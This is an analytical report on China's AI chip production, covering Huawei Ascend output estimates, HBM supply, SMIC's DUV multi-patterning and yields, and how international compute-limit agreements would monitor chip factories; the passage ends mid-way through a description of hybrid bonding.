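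Both sides of this dispute have a stake in it. Nvidia wanted the controls loosened, and McGuire helped design them as an official. The estimates also aren't fully independent, because Epoch AI, the Institute for Progress and Nvidia all drew on SemiAnalysis. If SemiAnalysis has misjudged CXMT or SMIC, several of these figures are wrong in the same direction. But only a very large error would change the ranking, because Huawei's output in 2026 would have to be about 25 times Epoch AI's estimate to match Nvidia's.

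UDN reports that Bernstein put China's AI compute in 2025 at 14 percent of America's. This estimate looks out of line probably because it includes imported chips, which made up most of China's supply that year. Tom's Hardware reports in *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* that Nvidia shipped 2.2 million of the 4 million accelerators sold in China in 2025.

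Counting only Huawei leaves out about half of the accelerators shipped by companies other than Nvidia and AMD. In the same breakdown, Huawei shipped 812,000 of about 1.64 million, Alibaba's chip unit 265,000, and Cambricon and Kunlunxin about 116,000 each. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of China's domestic AI compute, which implies that most of the other companies' chips are much weaker. On that assumption, China as a whole would produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Including other companies also raises the US total, since McGuire put Google's 2025 output at about a third of Nvidia's. The ratio between the countries therefore changes little, but a breakout would draw on the larger Chinese total.

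### A small share of a very large total

These percentages compare China's output with Nvidia's, so they can fall while China's output rises, and they don't measure its ability to break out of a compute cap. In McGuire's high case, Huawei's annual output more than triples between 2025 and 2027, from about 630,000 to 2 million H100-equivalents, while its output as a percentage of Nvidia's falls by more than half. In Epoch AI's model with only Chinese HBM, output grows about eightfold from 2026 to 2028, while its share only doubles.

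A small share of a huge total can still be a large amount. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two separate estimates of all the AI compute in China, one based on supply and the other on demand. Both came to roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though with confidence only to within an order of magnitude. Huawei's expected production for 2026 alone is nearly a third of that.

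The sceptics' figures are also forecasts of what companies will do under present incentives. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will put about 9 percent of its DRAM wafers into HBM in 2026. A government that urgently wanted more compute could demand a larger share if CXMT had the equipment. But a complete cut-off would also reduce the supply of foreign HBM. About 43 percent of the compute that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 depends on that memory, and once the stockpile is gone, Huawei could replace it only by smuggling or from Chinese factories.

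## The case for monitoring domestic chip factories whatever their present output

Epoch AI and McGuire forecast what Huawei will make if it continues its present business. People who design compute agreements worry more about what a member state could make after leaving one. A foundry that produces few accelerators this year can produce many more later if it has the machines. The designers therefore want inspectors in Chinese plants even if the sceptics are right about output in 2026.

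### The limits in the proposals

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that fears superintelligence would cause human extinction. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for any above 10²². Developers could use at most 10²³ operations to train existing models further. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would cover models no larger than some already in public use. MIRI set the limit this low partly because better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability about threefold a year.

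A separate rule for hardware would require owners to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared, monitored facility. By MIRI's calculation, a cluster of that size would need a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The rule would also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. A cluster of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs would exceed the memory limit with 11 chips but would need 21 to exceed the limit on computing speed.

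Koopmanschap and Barten compare the draft with seven other proposals. Three of the seven set numerical limits: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*.

| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Ban on computing speed above |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²⁴ operations | – (monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents) |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ | – |
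| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁹ a second, about 10,000 H100s |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ a second, about 100,000 H100s |

How much a small chip industry matters depends largely on where the compute limit is set. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass MIRI's limit in just over a day, but would need more than three years to pass a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

### What a departing member would keep

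Under the draft agreement, inspectors would follow AI chips from the factory to the data centre, including HBM production, testing and packaging. Members could normally sell each other chips, which last only a few years, but sales of equipment for making AI chips, even within one country, would need the consent of both the United States and China, the first members of the governing council. MIRI's reason for the stricter rule on equipment is that a factory can keep producing for many years, even after its government has withdrawn from the agreement.

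The council could also cap annual production of AI chips, allowing enough to replace old chips and expand the stock modestly. This would keep the stock small, but factories would keep their machines. If a government withdrew from the agreement, a factory that had been running at a tenth of its capacity could increase its output up to tenfold. The 2015 Iran deal addressed the same problem by limiting centrifuges as well as uranium.

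MIRI would require a withdrawing state to give a year's notice and, during that year, to give up its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable. MIRI concedes that this would be hard to enforce, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. It also suggests kill switches, or hardware locks that need several countries' approval to keep a chip running. These could disable a state's existing chips, but a state with its own designers and foundry could make new ones without these controls.

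In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly think it would be difficult to make members' shared export controls withstand a member's later decision to break the agreement.

As a fallback, the draft would end all production of new AI chips if governments could not monitor production or prevent smuggling. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, also from MIRI, treats ending production as a separate plan. Advanced chip factories are few, expensive and fragile, and rivals could confirm a shutdown from satellite images and electricity use. The paper rates the technology for verifying shutdowns as ready, but says inspections of working factories still need significant effort. Because the plan would not affect existing chips, it would lose value with delay. In 2025 the paper projected that the world's AI compute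 would grow tenfold within two years.

### Secret factories and declared ones

Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors use cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits at declared factories to check that each plant has the capacity its owner claims and makes nothing unauthorised. Other governments would have to find a secret factory before they could inspect it. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a plant for frontier chips too large and complex to hide today, and they expect that to hold for some years. But they expect secret construction to become feasible as better training methods reduce the compute needed for a violation, because a smaller and simpler factory would then be enough.

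The number of wafers a violator needs could shrink quickly. By a rough calculation, 10,000 H100-equivalents take about 12,700 Ascend 910Cs, or 25,000 working dies. At a 30 percent yield, which gives 24 working dies per wafer, that is about 1,050 wafers. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, a violator would need only 370 H100-equivalents after three years, or 39 wafers. These would fit in two of the 25-wafer boxes that factories usually use.

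A secret factory would not shrink nearly as much as the number of wafers it had to make, because finishing one wafer takes almost every kind of machine that finishing thousands takes. A government that wanted 39 wafers would probably find it easier to divert them from a declared plant that processes tens of thousands a month. Lower thresholds would therefore make accurate wafer counts at known factories more important well before anyone had a good reason to build a secret one.

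Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to fail before the search for secret chip factories. They argue that, at any threshold, a secret factory would be larger and easier to find than the data centre that used its chips. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. With 100, the data centre fits in a 12-metre container.

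They are confident about factories because there are few suppliers. Scher and Thiergart likewise think that tracking components such as EUV machines could probably prevent covert chip production for years. But CXMT is learning to make HBM, and SMIC makes Ascend dies without EUV, so tracking EUV machines would reveal nothing about SMIC's present output. Inspectors would have to track DUV machines, which are far more common and which ordinary chip factories also use.

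### Where ordinary chips end and AI chips begin

The draft agreement defines advanced chips as those made at 28 nm or finer and treats AI chips as a subset, but states that no clear line separates the two. MIRI expects monitoring to have little effect on other products, because AI chips are easy to recognise by their large amounts of HBM and their circuits for multiplying matrices. HBM is already a less reliable sign, because Huawei's Ascend 950PR probably has none.

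Chipmaking machines are harder to classify than chips. The draft restricts sales of equipment for making AI chips but lets members freely trade equipment for making other advanced chips. If Patel and colleagues are right that most 7 nm tools can also work on a 28 nm line, a member could build a large 28 nm industry within the rules and convert part of it after leaving the agreement.

Negotiators could close the gap by treating every such tool as AI equipment, but that would give the United States a veto over Chinese factories that make chips for cars and washing machines. They could also send inspectors to those factories, which would greatly increase the number of sites to watch.

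The draft's research ban raises the same difficulty. It would prohibit advances in making AI-relevant chips, which would formally bar SMIC from improving the process it uses for Ascends. But SMIC could use most of the same improvements for phone processors, so China would also give up progress in ordinary electronics.

### Secrecy and the cost of a halt

Inspectors at SMIC would learn things that China has good reason to hide. To tell whether dies are missing, they would have to compare wafers entering the plant with working chips leaving it, which requires knowing the yield. Yield is a trade secret, and American officials who set export controls would like to know SMIC's. At a plant that supplied the armed forces, production records could also reveal how many chips the military was buying.

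The draft agreement responds with confidentiality rules like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff face criminal penalties for leaks. It also cites a 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, under which inspectors stayed outside the plants and could weigh or x-ray departing vehicles large enough to carry a missile. The treaty is a weak precedent for chips because one person can carry a box of wafers. MIRI accepts that chips are harder to monitor than missiles, since their appearance reveals little about what they can do, and leaves the monitoring methods for an annex.

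The draft also protects China by requiring the council to approve challenge inspections by consensus. Any member could request one at a suspected site, with access within 24 hours, but China could block an inspection at SMIC, as the United States could at an American plant. Routine monitoring would continue after a veto, but other members would lose a check on a factory whose records they distrusted. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty problems out of their analysis and note that these may constrain monitoring before technical limits do. Their conclusion that governments could monitor chip production is a technical one and doesn't show that China would admit inspectors.

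A halt in production would also hurt people outside AI. The draft would stop only AI chip production at a factory that inspectors could not track, so in principle SMIC could keep making phone processors on the same lines. But other governments could verify this only with inspectors inside. From a distance, they could confirm only a complete shutdown. Most of the lost production would be chips for other uses, judging by SMIC's 2025 output. China would have to weigh that loss against the secrets inspectors might learn.

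MIRI prefers to let production continue under supervision because it wants to keep the benefits of permitted AI and regards the right to make and own AI chips as a reason for countries to join.

### Whether controls create the industry they are meant to prevent

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only states with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. The offer appeals to countries that cannot make such chips, but the threat of exclusion also gives them a reason to learn to make them. Critics of export controls, including Global Times, say the controls have already had this effect in China.

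Huawei's heavy spending on chipmaking equipment began only after the export controls of 2022, which fits the argument that the controls spurred it. However, China had already made domestic chip production a national goal in its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, so some of this spending would probably have come anyway. The controls have also kept out EUV machines and made HBM scarce. They seem to have increased China's determination to make its own chips while reducing its ability to do so, and the evidence so far doesn't show which effect is larger.

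An agreement that guaranteed members access to foreign chips would weaken the commercial reason for a costly domestic industry, but a government that thought the agreement might collapse would still want its own factories for security. If the critics are right that pressure speeds up self-sufficiency, China will have more domestic capacity to rely on if it leaves an agreement, which strengthens the case for monitoring that capacity. A fully domestic supply chain would also be harder to monitor, because inspectors would have no foreign suppliers' sales records to check against the country's declarations.

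## How many working logic dies DUV lithography can yield

The supply of logic dies in a surge would depend on how many wafers a state's advanced factories could process and how many working dies they got from each wafer. China's factories have only DUV machines, which need repeated steps to make fine patterns. These steps slow production and ruin some dies. SMIC does not publish the yield or capacity of its advanced lines, and outside estimates of capacity for 2026 range from under 20,000 to 60,000 wafers a month.

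### What one exposure can resolve

A simple formula gives the finest pattern that a lithography machine, or scanner, can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

Pitch is the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, so half of it is roughly the width of a line. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. It stays below 1 in air, but immersion scanners reach 1.35 by keeping a thin layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer, as Kwang and Lee explain in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* The factor k₁ depends on things a factory can tune, such as the light-sensitive coating on the wafer and the angle of the light. It cannot go below 0.25 in a single exposure, and 0.28 is close to the best that factories achieve in production.

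With 193 nm light, the formula gives 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or 40 nm, which means lines at a pitch of 80 nm. The theoretical limit is a pitch of 71 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so the same calculation gives a pitch of 23 nm, even though the optics in most EUV machines have an aperture of only 0.33.

Many features of an advanced Chinese chip are too fine for DUV to print in one exposure. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut through Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor that SMIC made on its N+3 process, and measured the layers. The fins are thin ridges of silicon that carry current through each transistor. The metal layers above them, numbered from M0 upwards, are the wiring.

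| Layer in N+3 | Pitch | Likely method |
|---|---|---|
| Fins | about 32 nm | quadruple patterning |
| Gates | 57 nm | double patterning |
| M0 | 32.5 nm | quadruple patterning |
| M1 | 38 nm | double patterning |
| M2 | 40 nm | double patterning |
| M3 | 44 nm | double patterning |
| M4 to M6 | 80–82 nm | single exposure |
| M7 to M11 | 128–148 nm | single exposure |

The methods for the gates and M3 are inferred from their pitches. The pitches of M4 to M6 are almost exactly at the calculated limit for a single exposure.

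### Building fine lines from coarse ones

The simplest way past the limit is to repeat the printing and etching. To make lines at a pitch of 40 nm, a factory first prints every other line, at a pitch of 80 nm, and etches them into a hard layer. It then coats the wafer again and prints the lines in between. The new lines have to land exactly midway. If they land 3 nm off, the 20 nm gaps become 17 nm on one side and 23 nm on the other, and wires that come too close can short-circuit.

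This alignment between exposures is called overlay, and each additional exposure is another chance for misalignment. According to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, export rules stop ASML from selling China scanners that align more accurately than 1.5 nm, while ASML's best machines achieve less than 1 nm.

Self-aligned double patterning avoids part of the problem by printing only once:

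1. The factory prints temporary lines, called mandrels, at twice the final pitch.
2. It coats the wafer with a thin, even film that also covers the sides of the mandrels.
3. It etches the film off the flat surfaces, which leaves a narrow strip, or spacer, on each side of every mandrel.
4. It removes the mandrels, so two spacers remain for each line it printed.
5. It etches the layer below using the spacers as a mask, then uses further masks to cut the lines where the circuit needs breaks.

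In quadruple patterning, the factory uses the spacers as new mandrels and repeats the cycle, so each printed line yields four. Ahmad and Wagner concluded that SMIC makes the fins this way, starting with mandrels 128 nm apart and halving the spacing to 64 nm and then 32 nm.

A layer's pitch determines how many rounds of patterning it needs. Double patterning at M0's pitch would require mandrels 65 nm apart, which is below the 71 nm limit, so SMIC has to use quadruple patterning. M2 can use double patterning because its mandrels are 80 nm apart, but SMIC could shrink its pitch only slightly before that layer needed quadruple patterning too.

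In self-aligned patterning, the thickness of a deposited film sets the spacing of the lines, so overlay matters less. But the method can draw only long parallel lines, and the masks that cut them still have to align. Slight variations in mandrel width and film thickness also carry over into the final pattern. In the Kirin 9030, Ahmad and Wagner found M0 wires whose widths alternated between about 21.5 and 24 nm, in trenches visibly narrower at the bottom than those of M1 and M2.

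The extra steps also reduce how many wafers a factory can process. In 2023 Patel and colleagues counted more than 60 lithography layers in SMIC's 7 nm process, about 40 of them critical. They assumed that a scanner could expose 165 layers an hour, half the rate ASML claims for its latest version. They had heard that SMIC's first 7 nm factory would have 15 of these scanners. Running without a break, 15 scanners could expose about 1.8 million layers a month, enough for 30,000 wafers with 60 layers each. If a finer process needed 75 layers, the same scanners could handle only 24,000 wafers.

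Factories typically need at least a day per mask layer, so 15 more layers would also add at least two weeks to each wafer's production time. Patel and colleagues estimated that processing a 5 nm wafer without EUV would cost about 20 percent more, not counting the extra dies lost to defects.

### From N+1 to N+3

SMIC's first known 7 nm-class chip was a Bitcoin miner called MinerVa. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to learn how they were made, describes it in *SMIC’s Next Generation Process*. The firm placed the process, N+1, in the 7 nm group because of the size of its standard cells, the small blocks from which designers assemble logic. Clarke notes in *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* that N+1's transistors and wires were nonetheless spaced more loosely than usual. Mining chips are small and repeat one simple circuit, so they are an easy first product.

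The next process, N+2, appeared in 2023 in the Kirin 9000S, the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. TechInsights measured the die at 107 square millimetres and found features smaller than those of SMIC's 14 nm process but larger than those of 5 nm chips. The heise article *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports claims that N+2 closely copies N7, TSMC's original 7 nm process.

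N+3 followed in late 2025 with the Kirin 9030. The table compares N+3 with N+2 and with N6, an improved TSMC 7 nm process that uses some EUV. The figures come from Ahmad and Wagner, except the density of N+2, which is a rough calculation from the size of its standard cells.

| Process | Cell height | Gate pitch | M0 pitch | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 252 nm | 63 nm | 40 nm | about 93 |
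| SMIC N+3 | 228 nm | 57 nm | 32.5 nm | 113.4 |
| TSMC N6 | 240 nm | 57 nm | 40 nm | 107.7 |

SMIC achieved this density partly by redesigning the cells. The new cells use only two fins per transistor, have a narrow break between neighbouring cells, and put the electrical contact on top of the working part of the gate instead of beside it. TSMC's N6 does not put the contact there, which helps explain why its cells are 5 percent taller and its density 5 percent lower.

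### Why the "5 nm" label is disputed

SMIC never published a roadmap that gave N+3 a size in nanometres. Before the teardowns, observers thought the Kirin 9030 was a 5 nm chip, a 6 nm chip or an improved N+2 chip, according to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) confirmed that the chip uses N+3 and found the process "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. By Ahmad and Wagner's measure, TSMC's 5 nm process has roughly 138 million transistors per square millimetre, and N+3 is about 18 percent less dense.

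Transistor density depends on several layers, so comparing processes by one layer can mislead. N+3's M0 pitch of 32.5 nm is finer than the 36 nm on Intel's latest processors, which use a much more advanced process, but M0 only connects transistors within a cell. Huawei's roadmap, according to Epoch AI, lists 155 million transistors per square millimetre for its 2025 phone chips, over a third more than Ahmad and Wagner found.

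"Improved 7 nm" is the better description for estimating production. Ahmad and Wagner think a future N+4 could reach the density of TSMC's 5 nm process without EUV, but it would probably need quadruple patterning for M2 and perhaps M1. They expect the step from N+3 to N+4 to be harder than the one from N+2 to N+3, and to increase density by about 20 percent.

Teardowns are good evidence of density but weak evidence of yield, because phones on sale contain only dies that passed testing. In 2023, Patel and colleagues saw signs of good yield on N+2 in the Kirin 9000S's clean internal structures and the small differences between phones. A TechInsights analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware expected "significant yield challenges" on N+3 because of its fine metal pitch, but neither judgement was based on a count of failed dies.

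### Working dies per wafer

Chipmakers estimate yield from the size of a die and the number of defects:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Y is the share of dies that work, A is the area of a die in square centimetres, and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. A die has A × D fatal defects on average, and if defects fall at random, the formula gives the chance that it has none. Doubling the area squares the yield, so if half the dies work at one size, only a quarter work at twice that area.

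As an example, Epoch AI assumes a 70 percent yield for the Kirin 9020, a 137-square-millimetre phone processor made on the N+2 process. The defect density is then −ln(0.70) / 1.37, or about 0.26 per square centimetre. At that density, the yield is exp(−4.00 × 0.26), or 35 percent, for the 400-square-millimetre die of an Ascend 950, and 18 percent for the 665-square-millimetre die of a 910C.

A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres or 80 of 665 square millimetres, not counting incomplete dies at the edge. The table shows annual production at 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year, using Epoch AI's assumption that a fifth of packages fail in assembly.

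| | Ascend 950 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 35% | 18% |
| Working dies per wafer | 50 | 14 |
| Working dies a year | 12 million | 3.4 million |
| Two-die packages | 6 million | 1.7 million |
| Packages that survive assembly | 4.8 million | 1.4 million |
| H100-equivalents | 2.4 million | 1.1 million |

A 950 counts for less than a 910C in H100-equivalents, but a wafer of 950 dies provides more than twice as much compute as a wafer of 910C dies. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* likewise argues that Chinese chip designers in general could achieve reasonable yields and large volumes by using advanced packaging to join smaller dies.

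These numbers are only as reliable as the assumed 70 percent. The Kirin 9020 uses N+2, whereas the Ascend 950 uses N+3, which is harder to make. If N+2 had 60 layers and N+3 needed ten more, with the same defect rate per layer, the defect density would rise to 0.30 and the yield of a 950 die would fall to 30 percent. The formula also leaves out dies that have no fatal defects but fail because they run too slowly or use too much power.

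Other simplifications make the estimate too pessimistic. Defects tend to cluster, so more dies have no defects than the formula predicts. Murphy's model, a common alternative that allows for uneven defects, gives yields of 38 percent for the 950 die and 22 percent for the 910C die from the same starting point. Accelerators also contain many copies of the same circuit, so designers can switch off a faulty copy and sell the die as a slightly weaker product.

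### What the reported yields imply

Journalists have published several yield figures for Ascend chips, mostly from unnamed sources. The formula converts each figure to a defect density, which then gives a yield for the smaller 950 die.

| Report | Yield of a 665 mm² die | Defects per cm² | Yield of a 400 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 910C | 20% | 0.24 | 38% |
| Early 910B | 50% | 0.10 | 66% |
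| Ascend, February 2025 | 40% | 0.14 | 58% |
| Huawei's target | 60% | 0.08 | 74% |

The early figures come from one report relayed by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. The 910B and 910C use the same kind of die, so the figures conflict if both describe single dies. They roughly agree if the 910C figure counts packages in which both dies work, because a 50 percent yield per die would leave about 25 percent of packages working. TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025) takes the later figures from the Financial Times. Huawei was still using TSMC-made dies at the time, so the 40 percent figure may partly reflect TSMC's manufacturing.

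One other source is consistent with the 40 percent yield. In 2023 Patel and colleagues reported hearsay that N+2 had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, twice as many as TSMC's 5 nm and 6 nm processes. That defect density implies a 39 percent yield for a 910C die.

Other reports suggest lower yields. Tom's Hardware writes that about four in five of the dies SMIC makes for Cambricon, a rival designer, miss their targets for defects, speed or voltage, but we would need the area of those dies to compare them with Huawei's. A 2025 Korean press article, which Nenni reposted in *Huawei, the leader in Chinese semiconductor development*, forecast a yield of about 30 percent for SMIC's "5 nm" process, compared with over 90 percent at TSMC, because a step that takes one or two exposures with EUV takes at least four with DUV. A reply in the same forum argued that such forecasts assume repeated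 printing and etching, and that self-aligned quadruple patterning is much simpler where the layout allows it. The later teardown indicates that SMIC uses quadruple patterning for N+3's finest layers.

If the 30 percent yield forecast referred to a 140-square-millimetre phone chip, it would imply 0.86 defects per square centimetre, and only 3 percent of Ascend 950 dies would work. At that yield, Huawei would need nearly 50,000 wafers a month to make the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026. If Huawei comes anywhere near that output, the yield on N+3 must be considerably higher. A yield of 35 to 60 percent for the Ascend 950 die, or 50 to 85 working dies per wafer, fits most of the reports.

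### How many wafers China can process

Estimates of capacity disagree more than estimates of yield. In February 2026 Nikkei reported that China was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers at the 7 nm and 5 nm levels, presumably a month, and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) relays the report and adds that, according to some sources, Beijing wants another 500,000 by 2030. Five months before the Nikkei report, Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC alone would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these estimates conservative.

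The gap may exist partly because Nikkei's figure is for output, while Patel and colleagues estimated capacity, which can include lines not yet running fully.

Chip sales offer a rough check. At a 70 percent yield, one wafer gives about 320 phone processors, so if Huawei needed 50 million a year, it would use about 13,000 wafers a month. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s would take another 4,500 a month at a 35 percent yield. The total of 17,500 wafers a month is close to Nikkei's figure, but it leaves out the 910C, for which Huawei still had some TSMC dies, as well as server processors and other companies' chips.

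By contrast, 45,000 wafers a month would be enough for over 170 million phone processors a year. Patel and colleagues say Huawei used 190 million a year before the US ban, when it sold far more phones than it does now. SMIC could have installed the equipment for 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, but it is hard to see which products would have used that many chips. Nikkei's figure looks closer to actual production at the start of 2026.

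Patel and colleagues also write that 20,000 wafers a month could produce "millions of Ascend die per month". That cannot be right, because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, even with no defects. The claim would hold if it meant dies per year.

Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, has joined SMIC in producing 7 nm chips and expects to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to Reuters reporting relayed by heise. Biren, a Chinese designer of AI chips, plans to use the line. Ahmad and Wagner say that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong because the government told it to. The license saves Hua Hong years of development, though it still has to obtain the machines and learn to run the processes.

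Huawei is also building its own factories. Patel and colleagues cite reports that these factories' combined output could exceed SMIC's in 2026. Nikkei's national total makes that unlikely for the start of the year, and the plants Nikkei names seem to be at an early stage. One, PengXinWei, runs pilot lines and research for Huawei, and another, Dongguan Guangmao, is aiming for chips more advanced than 10 nm. If these plants succeed, an inspection regime would have to track advanced wafers at several companies instead of one.

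Nikkei itself doubts that China can meet its expansion targets, because export controls limit the supply of machines.

### Whether logic or memory runs short first

Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that by the end of the year HBM would replace SMIC as the limit on Ascend production. The arithmetic supports this claim for chips that use Chinese HBM. At 50 working dies per wafer, SMIC would need about 1,000 wafers a month to make the logic for the 240,000 such chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026.

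Yet in July 2026 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, described chipmakers competing for logic capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's 7nm capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. SMIC's results also seem to indicate a shortage. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC used 93.7 percent of its capacity in the second quarter and told customers to expect higher prices. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the share rose to 97.3 percent in the third quarter.

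However, SMIC's utilisation rate, like its profits, covers the whole company, and most of its wafers are for older kinds of chips. Consumer electronics brought in 40.6 percent of its third-quarter revenue. Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* reports that Zhao Haijun, its co-chief executive, credited AI with some of the growth, but the examples he gave were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. Factories usually make such chips on mature nodes, not at 7 nm.

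The DIGITIMES report is more relevant, and it is compatible with the claim about HBM. Fifteen designers compete for wafers that SMIC also needs for phone processors, so a small designer can have memory but no logic dies, while Huawei has logic dies but no memory. The Ascend 950PR, which probably needs no HBM, also lets Huawei use more logic dies than the HBM supply would allow.

In a surge, a government could end the competition for advanced wafers by assigning them all to a single accelerator. The table shows how many H100-equivalents China could then make each year with Ascend 950 dies, assuming it had enough memory for all of them and a fifth of packages failed in assembly.

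| Wafers a month | 35% yield | 58% yield |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (Nikkei, early 2026) | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| 60,000 (Patel and colleagues, 2026) | 7 million | 12 million |
| 100,000 (China's target for 2027–28) | 12 million | 20 million |

Even the lowest figure is almost three times Huawei's expected output for 2026, so logic would probably not be the first input to run short if a surge began now. That could change as Chinese memory production grows. Zhao told reporters that the industry expects a severe shortage of chip capacity from 2027 until at least mid-2028. After that, he said, the supply of AI memory may roughly match demand while processors remain scarce.

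## Making up for older transistors by stacking and by design

SMIC will trail TSMC in transistor density for years. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030. Huawei can partly compensate with better chip design, and how much this helps a surge depends on how much compute comes out of each wafer:

compute per wafer = working silicon × transistors per mm² × operations per transistor

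SMIC's process sets the transistor density, but designers can influence how much of the silicon works and how much arithmetic each transistor does. Some of their methods make each accelerator faster without getting more compute out of a wafer.

### Die size and package size

The simplest way to speed up an accelerator is to enlarge its logic die, up to the limit of about 850 square millimetres. On a process with many defects, this wastes silicon. The table uses the yield formula with 0.26 fatal defects per square centimetre, the density implied by a 70 percent yield for a small phone chip.

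| Die area | Yield | Working dies per wafer | Working silicon per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 mm² | 59% | 182 | 36,000 mm² |
| 400 mm² | 35% | 50 | 20,000 mm² |
| 665 mm² | 18% | 14 | 9,500 mm² |
| 800 mm² | 12% | 8 | 6,500 mm² |

Huawei's 910C uses two 665-square-millimetre dies, and its successor, the 950, uses two of 400 square millimetres. The smaller dies give each package 40 percent less logic area, but each wafer yields about twice as much working silicon.

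Dies of 200 square millimetres would nearly double the working silicon again. But data would have to cross more gaps between dies, which takes extra circuits and power, and each additional die is another chance for assembly to fail. If 98 percent of die placements succeeded, 96 percent of two-die packages would work but only 85 percent of eight-die packages.

Huawei nonetheless plans to put more silicon in each package. The Ascend 970, planned for late 2028, is supposed to be four times as fast as the 950, but SMIC's N+4 process should increase density by only 20 percent. With the same circuits and clock speed, the 970 would need 3.3 times as much logic silicon, or nearly seven dies of the 950's size. Putting more dies in each package would speed up work that has to pass data between them, because links inside a package are faster than links between packages, but it would not increase the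 total compute from a fixed supply of wafers.

### Fewer bits and more specialised circuits

Designers can get more operations from the same silicon by using shorter numbers. The area of a multiplier is roughly proportional to the square of the numbers' length in bits, so an 8-bit multiplier is about a quarter the size of a 16-bit one. Other circuits shrink less, so chips usually double their speed when the number of bits halves. The Ascend 950 performs 2,000 trillion operations a second in 4 bits, twice its speed in 8 bits. If its 16-bit speed is half its 8-bit speed, as on the H100, it is slower than the 910C in 16 bits, and its advantage in raw operations comes entirely from shorter numbers.

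Numbers with fewer bits are less precise, which limits their use. DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in 8 bits in 2024, but developers use 4-bit arithmetic mainly to run finished models. Nvidia also gains more from 4-bit arithmetic than Huawei does. Nvidia's B300 is about 4.5 times as fast as Huawei's 950 in 8 bits and 6.75 times as fast in 4 bits.

Specialised circuits do more work per transistor because they leave out functions that a general processor needs. AI accelerators already do this, with large blocks that only multiply matrices, so the easiest gains are gone. Huawei gave up some specialisation with the Ascend 950. Earlier Ascends applied each instruction to a long row of numbers, which uses silicon efficiently but is hard to program. The 950 adds support for the more flexible method that Nvidia's software uses, which takes up some die area. A government that needed to run only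 a few models could reverse that choice, but it would need a new chip and new software.

### Hybrid bonding and LogicFolding

Designers can also stack dies vertically. HBM makers usually join layers with tiny balls of solder, which are too large and sparse to connect the two halves of a logic circuit. Hybrid bonding uses no solder. He (2026), in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*, describes the process:

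1. The factory aligns two wafers, each with copper pads set in a layer of oxide, and presses them together.
2. It heats them slowly, and the two oxide layers bond into one.
3. The copper pads expand towards each other and fuse, forming continuous metal connections.

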